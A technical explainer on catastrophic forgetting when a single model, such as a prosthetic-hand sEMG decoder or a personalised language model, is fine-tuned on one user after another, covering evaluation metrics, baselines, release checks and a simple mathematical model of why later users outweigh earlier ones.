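# Catastrophic forgetting when one model is updated across many users in turn

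## Updating one model as users arrive in turn

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose, often abruptly, what it learned from old data when it is trained on new data. Anyone who personalises a model faces a form of this in which the new data comes from a new person. One example is the decoder in an artificial hand, a network that uses the electrical activity of the forearm muscles, recorded by electrodes on the skin (surface electromyography, or sEMG), to identify which of a dozen gestures the wearer is making. In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on recordings from wearer 1, then on wearer 2's alone, and so on up to wearer 27, using the same set of gestures throughout. By the end, with no safeguard against forgetting, accuracy for earlier wearers had dropped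 by an average of 18 to 21 percentage points from its level right after each wearer's turn. Average accuracy over all 27 people was 63 to 64%.

After training on wearer 1, the decoder goes through 26 further rounds of training on signals from other people's arms. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report averages for this condition and no separate figure for wearer 1, but if wearer 1's loss were average, the decoder would now misread about an additional one in five stretches of wearer 1's signal. This loss would come from changes in the decoder, since wearer 1's muscles are the same as before.

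A *user* is any person whose data the model learns from, also called a subject, participant, patient or wearer, depending on the field. *Earlier users* are people whose data was used in previous updates but is absent from the current one. *Held-out users* are people whose data is never used in training. Researchers test the model on them to see how well it generalises.

### What an update does to the weights

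A neural network computes its answers with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, a developer measures how wrong the answers are on some data (the *loss*, L) and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, many thousands of times over. This is gradient descent, and a single step is

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. *Fine-tuning* is the same procedure started from weights that somebody has already trained, usually with less data and smaller steps.

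*Sequential updating* means fine-tuning one set of weights on each user's data in turn, starting each round from the weights the last one produced. In round 27, the loss is computed only on user 27's data. Training changes the weights to reduce that user's errors, which will probably move them away from the values that suited earlier data, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Sequential updating with no measure against forgetting is called *naive updating* and is the usual lower baseline in experiments.

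The usual upper baseline is *joint training*, which pools all users' data, shuffles it and trains on the mixture. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which forgets when tasks come in turn can learn the same tasks when their examples alternate, so the forgetting is not caused by too little capacity in the network. However, joint training requires keeping everyone's data and going through it again whenever a user arrives. Even so, companies often retrain from scratch periodically.

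Changing every weight of a large model for each user takes a lot of compute and memory, so much recent work uses *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) instead. The developer freezes a weight matrix W₀, trains two thin matrices A and B, and uses W₀ + AB in the network. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Adapters are small enough to keep one per user, but a team can also share one across users. *Fints* (2025), a paper on personalising language models, separates methods that train one adapter on all users' logs from methods that train one for each user. If a team fine-tunes a shared adapter on one user after another, training on later users can overwrite what the adapter learned from earlier ones, just as it would with ordinary weights, although the frozen model underneath does not change.

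### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

*Forgetting* is the drop in a model's performance on a given user between the update on that user's data and some later update. *Stability* is how well the model maintains its performance on earlier users, and *plasticity* is how well it can still learn from the current user. Either stability or plasticity is easy to achieve alone. For example, a learning rate of zero gives perfect stability but prevents the model from learning from new users.

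Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, called this tension the stability-plasticity dilemma before anyone had demonstrated catastrophic forgetting. In their account, a recognition system must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, yet stay stable when irrelevant or often repeated ones arrive. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, also describe the opposite of forgetting, entrenchment, in which the patterns a network learned first become so fixed that it has trouble learning later ones.

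In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen showed that training a small network on new sums could erase the sums it had already learned. They taught it 17 sums involving the number 1 (from 1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9), and then 17 sums involving the number 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by round 15. Researchers in the 1980s already knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but some expected the damage to be mild. Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in network models of human memory.

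French recounts that both papers traced forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise. When one model serves many people, wearer 1's data can improve the results for wearer 2 only because they share weights, but for the same reason, training on wearer 2's data can worsen the results for wearer 1.

The decoder lost about a fifth of its accuracy, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network lost all of it. One likely reason is that people's forearms have much in common. Early work by McRae and Hetherington, described by French, supports this explanation. In that work, interference disappeared once they had pre-trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. Large pretrained models start from a similar position. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on a seminar of 23 researchers in October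 2025, who agreed that scale and pretraining change the trade-off between stability and plasticity. They left open when scale is enough protection and when a developer still needs an explicit remedy.

### Why a new person is usually a new domain

Researchers classify these problems by what changes between one batch of data and the next. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) defines the types using an input x, an answer y and a context c, which is the source of a sample. When users arrive in turn, c is the user.

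In *domain-incremental learning*, the model learns a mapping from x to y. The problem and the possible answers stay the same while the inputs shift, as when a driving system encounters new weather, and the model isn't told at test time which context a sample belongs to. In *class-incremental learning*, the set of answers grows. For example, a model sees cats and dogs, then later cows and horses, and must learn to tell all four apart, including cats from cows, which never appeared together in training. In *task-incremental learning*, the model receives the context c along with x.

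A change of user is normally domain-incremental. The label "fist" means the same gesture for every wearer, but anatomy, electrode placement and movement style change the signal that gesture produces. In *Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks in Physiological Signal Data*, Li, Li and Yuan (2024) contrast moving a heart-signal model from clinic recordings to wearable devices, which changes the domain, with extending a normal-or-abnormal classifier to name particular arrhythmias, which adds classes.

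Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ran a class-incremental version, in which they stayed with one person at a time and added gestures in three blocks of 12, 17 and 23. With naive updating, the model lost about 24 points after two additions, more than it lost after 26 changes of wearer. Class-incremental benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how much a model will lose when the user changes.

Language models do not quite fit the definition, because two users can type the same request when one wants three lines and the other wants a page. No mapping from x alone can satisfy both, whatever the order of training, and even joint training would produce a compromise. The model can do better only if it also receives c, some signal of who is asking, which makes the problem task-incremental.

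A product with user accounts usually has that signal, so its designer has options that were not available for the muscle decoder in the experiment. According to the 2022 paper by van de Ven and colleagues, a designer in the domain-incremental case cannot build a system that is guaranteed not to forget unless the system first identifies which domain it is in. When the context is known, the designer can prevent forgetting entirely by giving each context its own network.

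### Three arrangements of the weights

Whether earlier users can lose anything depends on which weights a new user's update can change.

The simplest approach is to update one shared set of weights for each user in turn. Each update can change all the weights that everyone else relies on, and nothing protects the model's performance for earlier users. The 27-wearer decoder was updated this way.

A developer can instead keep a separate copy of the model for each user, so that training on user 2's data doesn't change user 1's copy. *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on predicting how individuals answer surveys, describes a class of methods that fine-tune all of a language model's weights for each person. The copies take up a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand users need 14 terabytes. User 2 also gains nothing from what the model learned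 about user 1, which matters most when user 2 has supplied only a few examples.

Between these lies a shared model with *personal parts*, meaning parameters or stored state that belong to one user. One well-known recipe for language models goes by the name One PEFT Per User (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes low-rank adapters). As *PLUME* (2026) sets it out, the developer first trains one adapter on everybody's pooled data and merges it into the model, then trains a small adapter for each user on that user's data alone. Leaving out scaling factors, user u gets the weights

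W₀ + AB + AᵤBᵤ

where only the last term is personal. While W₀ + AB stays frozen, adding a user cannot harm anybody else. That protection ends with the freeze. If the team later fine-tunes the shared part on newcomers, every stored adapter sits on a base that it was not fitted to, and earlier users may lose accuracy after all.

Personal adapters also take up more storage with every added user and can overfit when a person's data is scarce or poor, according to *PLUME*. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) adds that knowledge is hard to transfer from adapters trained in isolation.

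### When the loss matters

Forgetting other users is easy to confuse with dropping one user's outdated preferences. Suppose a reader who bought thrillers for years now buys cookbooks. A recommender that stops suggesting thrillers to her has adapted correctly. If it also recommends fewer thrillers to everyone else because her data came last, it has forgotten other users. The two cases call for opposite treatment of old data. *Recency weighting*, which gives newer data more influence, suits a single person whose tastes change. Across people, it favours whoever arrived last, and sequential updating can produce this effect even if nobody chose it. In a talk that Kanan and colleagues summarise, Martin Mundt made the related point that a model cannot simply keep adding knowledge, because some of what it holds goes out of date and needs revising.

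Forgetting what was learned from earlier users matters when those users come back. It may be less severe than it looks. French describes experiments by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found cases of more severe loss. Even when relearning is quick, the returning user has to provide new data and wait, and someone who depends on a prosthetic hand may have little patience for that.

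Forgetting also matters when new users resemble earlier ones, because the model has lost knowledge that could have helped with the new users. Much of the work on electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain signals from the scalp, focuses on this problem. *Adaptive Data Compression and Reconstruction for Memory-Bounded EEG Continual Learning* (2026) defines stability as keeping knowledge that is useful for future people, and measures it on held-out users. Stability can also mean accuracy on earlier users, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which studies emotion recognition from EEG, also focuses on people the model has never seen. In its experiments with penalties on weight changes, the results depended on the order in which people arrived.

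Forgetting matters little when nobody will rely on the old behaviour again. If a manufacturer ships a pretrained decoder and each copy adapts to a single owner, that copy no longer needs to work well for the people in the original training set. Sometimes forgetting is the goal, as when a user withdraws consent and wants the influence of their data removed. Naive updating is a poor way to do this, because fast relearning suggests that traces of the data remain after accuracy has collapsed.

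Christopher Kanan, one of the organisers of the 2025 seminar, holds that "minimizing forgetting is the wrong goal". He would instead maximise retained competence and forward transfer (the help that earlier training gives with later tasks) per unit of computing. He still values retention, but objects to protecting old performance regardless of the trade-offs. The seminar's working group on evaluation took the compatible view that how much forgetting matters relative to adaptability depends on the application.

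Where forgetting does matter, developers have four kinds of remedy. *Replay* mixes stored or generated data from earlier users into the current update. *Regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights or outputs that mattered for earlier users. Its best-known form, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's estimated importance for earlier data. A *population model* is trained on many people together and meant to serve anyone without adaptation. It can stay fixed while separate personal parts are adapted to each user. An *ensemble* keeps several models and combines their predictions or their weights.

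## Measuring what earlier users lose

To judge whether any of these remedies works, a developer needs more than one accuracy figure from the end of training, because forgetting is a difference between two scores. The usual procedure comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who wrote it for a sequence of tasks. With users in place of tasks, it runs as follows:

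1. Set aside part of every user's data as a test set and never train on it.
2. Update the model on user 1, then user 2, and so on. After each update, test the model on every user, including those whose turn has not come.
3. Enter the results in a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on user j after updating on user i.

Each row of R is for one version of the model, and each column is for one user. The diagonal holds the model's accuracy for each user right after their turn. Entries below the diagonal are for earlier users, and entries above it are for people the model has not yet learned from. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) add a row 0 for the model before any personalisation and save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each update. In a live product the later users don't exist yet, so the team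 can only fill in the matrix up to the diagonal.

When the data is a continuous signal, neighbouring windows from one recording are nearly identical. If one goes into the training set and its neighbour into the test set, the diagonal comes out too high, which can exaggerate the later drop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore assigned whole repetitions of a gesture to either the training set or the test set. *Affect and Effect* splits the data within trials and acknowledges a small leak where the two parts meet.

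### The summary figures

With T users, four numbers summarise the matrix:

- final average accuracy = the mean of R(T, j) over all users j
- average forgetting = the mean of R(j, j) − R(T, j) over all users except the last
- backward transfer = the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over the same users, which is average forgetting with the sign reversed
- forward transfer = the mean of R(j−1, j) − b(j) over all users except the first, where b(j) is a baseline accuracy on user j

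Suppose a model A learns from three users and produces this matrix:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After updating on user 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| After updating on user 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| After updating on user 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Final average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.74 + 0.89) / 3 = 0.743. Accuracy has fallen by 0.30 for user 1 and 0.14 for user 2, so average forgetting is 0.22 and backward transfer is −0.22.

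Forward transfer depends heavily on the baseline, even when it is calculated from the same matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use a network with random weights as the baseline. If the task is to pick one of twelve gestures, that network's accuracy is about 0.08, and model A's forward transfer is 0.51 − 0.08 = 0.43. Paula and colleagues use the model as it was before personalisation. If that was a population model that scored 0.70 for every user, forward transfer is 0.51 − 0.70 = −0.19, because training on one user made the model worse for the next.

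The other names are also used for more than one formula. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) measure forgetting from a task's best score, not from its score right after training on it. If accuracy on the first task goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, they count a loss of 0.3, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would count 0.2. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set negative losses to zero before averaging, so that one wearer's gain cannot offset another's loss. If user 2 in the example had gained 0.10 instead of losing 0.14, average forgetting would be 0.10 without this clipping and 0.15 with it. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which covers image recognition, defines backward transfer as the average of the entries below the diagonal. Model A would score 0.68 by that definition and −0.22 by the usual one.

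Measuring from the peak also overstates forgetting when test scores are noisy. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 0.80 and a team tests it on 100 fresh samples after each of 26 updates. The best score will probably be around 0.87 or 0.88, so the team will see seven or eight points of forgetting that never happened. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes this bias and a check for it. The check randomly splits the 160 responses to each prompt into two halves, uses one half to find the peak and the other to measure the drop, and averages the result over 100 splits. It can underestimate real forgetting, but a clearly positive result is good evidence of a loss.

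### A model that learns little has little to forget

A hypothetical model B scores 0.70, 0.68 and 0.69 on the three users, each measured just after learning that user, and 0.68, 0.67 and 0.69 at the end. Its average forgetting is 0.015, about a fifteenth of model A's. But its final average accuracy is 0.68, lower than A's 0.743, because it never learned any of the three users well.

A learning rate that is too low or a penalty on changing the weights that is too strong can produce a model like B. In *Affect and Effect*, backward transfer improved under such penalties partly because the models had learned less in the first place. To detect this problem, Ramakrishnan and colleagues average the accuracy on the training data over the last ten wearers and treat the network as frozen if the average falls below 60%. Their normal runs reached 94 to 95% on this measure, while runs in which training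 had collapsed reached 27 to 45%. The threshold would need resetting for a different task.

A more general check is the mean of the matrix's diagonal, often called learning accuracy, which is 0.89 for model A and 0.69 for model B. Chaudhry and colleagues compare each diagonal entry with the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data up to that point, and call the shortfall *intransigence*. If joint training would give 0.90 for every user, A's average intransigence is 0.01 and B's is 0.21.

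Dividing each loss by the starting accuracy shows what share of that accuracy was lost. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that falls from 100% to 80% with one that falls from 40% to 30%. The second loses fewer points but a larger share of its accuracy, 25% against 20%. However, this measure would still make model B look better than model A, since B loses about 2% of its accuracy and A loses about 25%. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) deals with cases like B by counting forgetting only on tasks that the method had learned to a set standard, and by reporting how many tasks met it. If that standard were 0.80, none of model B's users would count.

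Some designs have zero forgetting by construction. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes this for task-specific modules that are frozen after their own stage, and the same holds for a personal adapter on a frozen base. Reporting zero forgetting for such a system is accurate but uninformative, so readers should look at the matrix's diagonal and the storage used. Once a team has the matrix, it can report all of these measures with almost no extra work. For example, *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports learning accuracy, backward transfer, absolute and relative forgetting, and intransigence.

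However, User 1 ends at 0.68 under Model B and 0.60 under Model A, so a team that cares most about its worst-served user might reasonably prefer B.

### What to compare the figures with

Average forgetting of 0.22 could be good or bad, depending on how naive updating (the lower baseline) and joint training (the upper baseline) perform on the same users. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran both on ten biomedical text datasets in *MedCL-Bench*. Joint training averaged about 76% and naive updating between 19 and 36%, so a remedy that reached 50% would recover roughly half of the gap. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare naive updating with two remedies but not with joint training, so their results don't show how much of the decoder's remaining error comes from forgetting and how much from the difficulty of decoding muscle signals from 27 people with one small network.

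A third comparison is with the population model before any updates. If it already scored 0.70 for every user, model A's updates left user 1 with a lower score than before, and model B's three rounds of training produced no improvement.

Zeng and colleagues' figures for naive updating range from 19 to 36% solely because they trained the same network on the same ten datasets in eight different orders. Changing the order of people produces similar swings. *Affect and Effect* trained on the same people in five different orders and tested naive updating on one held-out person. The F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) ranged from 0.168 to 0.304. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) tested four methods designed to prevent forgetting on 50 task sequences in images, text, graphs and numerical data, and found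 high variability.

The order of updates also determines which users lose performance. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support models, accuracy on recognising a customer's intent fell from 99.5 to 25.9 when that task came first. When the order was reversed, intent recognition came last and scored 98.9, while the score for writing chatbot replies, now the first task, fell from 42.3 to 27.4. A result from a single order therefore reflects that order as much as the method. Testing every order is impossible with more than a handful of users, but testing five to ten random orders and reporting the spread alongside the mean will show whether the difference between two methods is larger than the effect of order.

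The mean over users can also hide a severe loss for a few of them. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 67% on a single benchmark when vision-language models were trained on one new domain at a time. The average over all benchmarks stayed flat because scores on unrelated benchmarks rose. The paper proposes a *worst-k curve*, which sorts the benchmarks by relative change and plots the average of the k worst for every k from one to all of them. The curve starts at the single worst result and ends at the ordinary mean. The same curve works for users. With thousands of users, the average for the worst 1% or 5% is a better guide than the single worst result, which may just come from a noisy test.

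Gains and losses can cancel within one user too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts how many test items go from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, instead of subtracting one accuracy from another. Some flips are only luck. In a multiple-choice test with k options, the paper estimates the share of right-to-wrong flips due to guessing as

(1 − a₁) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

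where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training. With four options and an accuracy of 0.70 both times, about 3% of items would flip from right to wrong by chance, and only flips beyond that are evidence of forgetting.

### When "stability" means something else

EEG studies that measure "stability" on new people use different entries of the matrix than measures of forgetting do. *Adaptive Data Compression and Reconstruction for Memory-Bounded EEG Continual Learning* defines stability as the average accuracy on all the people the model has not yet been updated on, computed after each update and then averaged over the updates. This uses only entries above the diagonal, and the paper's measure of plasticity uses only the diagonal. None of its four headline metrics includes an entry below the diagonal, so they cannot show whether accuracy for the first person fell after the model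 was updated on the second.

The two meanings of stability can give opposite results, as they do for Model A. Its average accuracy on future users rises from 0.49 after the first update to 0.52 after the second, so the model becomes more stable on this definition. Over the same update, accuracy for user 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

Testing on new people makes sense for a product used mostly by new people, such as a sleep monitor that a clinic lends to each patient for one night. But this measures generalisation, and a good score is no evidence that the model still works well for returning users. The quickest way to tell which of the two a paper measures is to check whether the model had already trained on the people in its test set. *Affect and Effect* reports results for new and returning users separately.

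### A test before each release

Model A's average score over all three users rises with each update, from 0.627 to 0.70 to 0.743. A team that tracked only this average would confidently release each version, even though user 1's decoder got worse both times. Zeng and colleagues call such losses "silent regressions" and propose their benchmark for auditing medical language models before an update is released.

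A basic release test needs a fixed test set for earlier users, a limit on how far any group's score may fall, and a copy of the current model. The team groups earlier users by, for instance, language, device version or date of arrival. Date of arrival matters because sequential updating tends to hurt the earliest users most. Before each release, the team runs the old and new models on the same test sets. If any group's score falls by more than the limit, say two points, the team does not release the new version. If the team finds a problem only after release, it restores the saved checkpoint. It should save the preprocessing settings with the weights, since a decoder may fail on signals scaled differently from those it was trained on.

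A limit on the loss from each update doesn't prevent slow decline. If 26 updates each lowered a group's accuracy by one point, they would all pass a two-point limit, and the group would end up 26 points down. The team should therefore also compare each group's accuracy with a fixed reference, such as its accuracy right after its own users' turns.

The limit also has to be larger than the noise. If the old and new models differ in correctness on 10% of a group's 500 test samples, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.4 points, so checking against a two-point limit will often lead to the wrong conclusion. With 5,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.4 points. Errors on samples from the same person tend to be correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger than these figures, and adding people to the test set helps more than adding samples from the same few people.

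Testing only after a long series of updates would miss temporary losses, which still affect anyone who uses the model before it recovers. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), accuracy on held-out tasks fell after some rounds of fine-tuning and recovered after others, in more than one task order.

### When there are no separate turns, no stored data or no labels

In a recommender system, each update usually brings new clicks from nearly everyone, so the model never finishes with one user before moving on to the next. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, therefore compare two time periods instead of users. They train an old model on the first period and a new one on both, and test each on held-out data from each period. Stability is 1 minus the new model's drop in performance from the old model on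 first-period data, and plasticity is its gain over the old model on second-period data.

The experiment used book reviews from 2013 and 2014, with half of the books in the second year given new identities to force a change. Stability was between 0.99 and 1.04 for three algorithms, so two of them did slightly better on the old data after retraining. The new model was trained on the old data again, so these figures apply to full retraining. Naive updating could do much worse.

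Sometimes a team isn't allowed to keep earlier users' test data, because of privacy rules or the users' own wishes. If the data can stay on the user's device, the device can run the test and send back only the score. Otherwise, the team can recruit volunteers who agree to long-term storage and resemble the main groups of users. Their results give some information about those groups, but not about any particular person. Training on an old test set makes it as unusable for measuring forgetting as deleting it would. *The CLEAR Benchmark* has a version in which each test set later becomes training data, and for that version it reports only accuracy on future data.

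Missing labels are easier to work around. If the old and new models give the same answer on 97% of a user's unlabelled samples, accuracy on those samples cannot have dropped by more than three points, whatever the right answers are. The actual drop may be smaller, because some changed answers may be improvements, but the bound is enough to approve an update that changes few answers. If many answers have changed, the team can ask some affected users for a short labelled session, such as making each gesture on request.

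For language models, which rarely repeat an answer word for word, Paula and colleagues compare probabilities instead. They adapted three models of about a billion weights or fewer to three tasks in turn, and after each stage ran them on a fixed reference set. For each prompt, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted and original models' probabilities for the next token:

D = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

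where the sum runs over every possible next token y, p is the adapted model's probability and p₀ the original's. D is zero if nothing has changed. They also tracked how spread out the probabilities were and how far the top token led the second. Training on arithmetic consistently produced the largest rise in D, and one of the three models, Gemma, drifted more than the others. In some cases these measures picked up harmful changes that the task scores had missed. A large D shows only that the model's behaviour has changed, which is also what successful personalisation does, so it is better suited to choosing which updates to examine than to rejecting them outright.

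## Why recent users outweigh earlier ones

Sequential updating hurts the earliest users most because each update overwrites part of what the model learned before, and what it learned from them has been through the most updates. A model with a single weight is enough to calculate the effect.

Suppose the model serves user k best when its weight θ equals θₖ*, and that the loss on user k's data is

h(θ − θₖ*)² / 2

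where h, the curvature, determines how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from θₖ*. The gradient is h(θ − θₖ*), so one step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from θ to θₖ* by 1 − ηh. After n steps the distance is ρ = (1 − ηh)ⁿ times what it was, and the weight is

θₖ = ρ θₖ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) θₖ*

This is a weighted average of the old value and the value that suits user k. The next update multiplies all of it by ρ, including user k's share, and so does every update after that. After K users, user j's share of the final weight is

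(1 − ρ) ρ^(K−j)

and the starting value keeps a share of ρ^K.

With ηh = 0.01 and n = 100, ρ is about 0.37. After ten users, the last one carries 63% of the weight, the ninth 23% and the eighth 8%. The first carries less than 0.01%, about 1/8,500 of the last user's weight, even though the model trained on each user's data for the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

If the users' best values vary independently around a population average, an average weighted in this way is as noisy as a plain average over (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) users, which is about 2.2 here. After training on ten users, the model therefore estimates the typical user's best value only about as well as a plain average over two users would.

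Real networks have many weights, and the curvature differs across directions in weight space. If user k's data doesn't constrain some combination of weights, h is zero in that direction, ρ is 1, and the values learned from earlier users don't change. If the data constrains that combination tightly, a few steps are enough to replace those values. A network can therefore forget much less than the one-weight formula predicts.

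### The same weighting, chosen on purpose

Engineers deliberately use these weights to track changing quantities. An exponential moving average replaces its current value s with αx + (1 − α)s whenever a new measurement x arrives. This is the update above with α = 1 − ρ, so fine-tuning for 100 steps per user amounts to a moving average over users with α = 0.63.

Recursive least squares, a method for fitting a linear model to a stream of data, has a *forgetting factor* λ that multiplies the influence of all old samples each time a new one arrives. With λ = 0.99, a sample 100 steps old has 37% of the newest sample's influence. A cruder method, the sliding window, gives the last m samples equal weight and older ones none.

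An engineer picks α, λ or m by considering how fast the source of the data changes. In sequential fine-tuning, the learning rate, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss determine the equivalent number. Developers usually tune the first two until the current user's accuracy looks good, and may never work out how much weight their choices give each user.

### When the newest user deserves more weight

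If users come from a population that isn't changing, their order carries no information and they should all count equally. For that, the update for user k has to move the weight 1/k of the way towards that user's best value, which is all the way for the first user, half of the way for the second and a tenth of the way for the tenth. The weight then ends up at the average of all the users' best values, as it would with joint training in this model. Some regularisation methods also count users equally, by adding up a penalty from each one.

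At ηh = 0.01, moving 1/k of the way takes 69 steps for the second user, about 10 for the tenth and one for the hundredth. A team that trains for 100 steps on every new user exceeds this schedule by more with each user.

Populations do change, for instance when a manufacturer moves the electrodes in a new version of its armband. Suppose the population average shifts by a random amount with variance q between one user and the next (a *random walk*), and each user differs from the current average by a random amount with variance r. After many users, the best weight for the newest one settles at

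α = (√(s² + 4s) − s) / 2, where s = q/r

The share of weight the newest user should get is the steady-state gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. It rises with the ratio of drift to noise, where the noise is the variation between people. If the variance of the drift is a tenth of the variance between people, the newest user should get 27% of the total weight.

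Solving the formula for s gives s = α²/(1 − α). A weight of 63% on the newest user is therefore right only if s is about 1.1, which would mean that the population average moves more between two consecutive users than individuals differ from that average. Such a large shift is implausible for 27 people wearing the same device in the same laboratory.

These weights are the best ones for serving the *next* user. They may work badly for an earlier user who comes back with the same arm or the same tastes as before, because the model has since adapted, correctly, to a change in the population.

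Weighting all users equally requires a learning rate that shrinks as users accumulate, but many teams keep it fixed. Karpel and Soudry (2026) worked out the best fixed rate for linear regression on T tasks in turn, with N gradient steps on each, in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*. When the tasks' true weights are drawn independently from one distribution, the best rate shrinks roughly in proportion to ln T / (NT). It has to be large enough for the influence of the starting weights to fade, but small enough for differences between tasks to average out. By this scaling, a team that has tuned the learning rate on sequences of 10 tasks can multiply it by about 0.03 to get a value for 1,000 tasks.

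Their proof assumes independent, equally scaled input features and very large numbers of samples and weights, but the same scaling held when they trained a two-layer network on images of handwritten digits with noisy labels. For tasks whose true weights rise and fall in a regular cycle, the best step size did not shrink to zero however long the sequence became, which agrees with the random-walk formula. They scored that case only on tasks at the same point in the cycle as the latest one, so the result does not cover users at other points.

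### Conflicting gradients and lopsided labels

In a network with many weights, a small step on user 2's data changes user 1's loss by approximately

−η g₁·g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two users' losses. If the gradients point in similar directions, both users gain. If they are nearly perpendicular, as researchers have found in sequential preference training of language models, user 1 hardly notices. If they point in opposite directions, user 1 loses.

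Right after user 1's turn, g₁ is close to zero, so this term is too. The harm then comes from curvature and grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so an update that moves them half as far does about a quarter of the harm. This holds only while the loss is roughly quadratic.

The output layer can cause a different kind of forgetting. A classifier usually ends with one adjustable offset, or bias, per label. The gradient of the standard training loss with respect to that bias is the average probability the model gives the label, minus the label's share of the data. Training therefore adjusts the biases until the model predicts each label about as often as it occurs in the current user's recordings.

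Suppose "rest" made up 10% of everyone's data until now but makes up 40% of the newest user's, while the other gestures keep their proportions to one another. If training changes only the biases, the odds of "rest" against "fist" become six times higher. If the model used to give a signal from user 1 a 50% probability of being "rest" and 50% of being "fist", it now gives "rest" 86%, even though it extracts the same features from the signal. Drawing equal numbers of each label in every update prevents this with little extra effort.

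When an update adds new labels and contains no examples of the old ones, every training step lowers the model's scores for the old labels. This may partly explain why Ramakrishnan and colleagues' decoder lost more accuracy from two additions of gestures than from 26 changes of wearer.

### Similar users, heavy users

Theories of forgetting are nearly always about a sequence of tasks. They apply to users only to the extent that a new user is like a new task, and two people wearing the same armband probably differ much less than two benchmark tasks do.

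In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) studied online learning, in which the model sees each sample once. They measured forgetting by how far the weights end up from each earlier task's best weights, and derived upper bounds on it for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. They then trained small networks on six tasks in turn to see whether the trends carried over.

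More data per task made forgetting worse on a benchmark that scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits differently for each task. When the number of samples per task rose from 1,500 to 5,000, backward transfer went from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 16, and final accuracy fell from 73% to 58%. One simple explanation is that, in the one-weight model, more training steps mean a smaller ρ. With batches of 128, 1,500 samples make about 12 steps and 5,000 make about 39.

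In a product, updates from heavy users can therefore overwrite what the model learned from light users. At ηh = 0.01, someone whose data fills 100 steps gets more than 63% of the weight, while someone with 10 steps of data gets less than 10%. Capping the number of steps per user limits this, but the model then learns less from the people who have supplied the most data.

Less similar tasks also caused more forgetting. Cao and colleagues measured backward transfer of +0.6 points when the final task's pixels were arranged as in the first task, and −5.5 points when all of them were scrambled differently. In their bounds, a larger gap between two tasks can never reduce forgetting. This conflicts with a 2021 finding by Ramasesh and colleagues, which they recount, that forgetting was worst at *intermediate* similarity. One plausible reason is that very different tasks use different features, so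 learning one doesn't disrupt the other. If so, the new user who causes the most forgetting may be one whose signals look familiar but mean something else.

### The order of arrival

Several recent papers prove that forgetting fades by itself if tasks arrive in random order. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) shows this for linear regression, even when no task ever repeats. The key assumption is *joint realisability*, meaning that some single set of weights w* solves every task perfectly. The learner also trains on each task until the error is zero, which moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the task. By Pythagoras' theorem,

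‖wₜ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖²

so an update can never take the weights further from the common solution. The larger the update, the more progress it makes.

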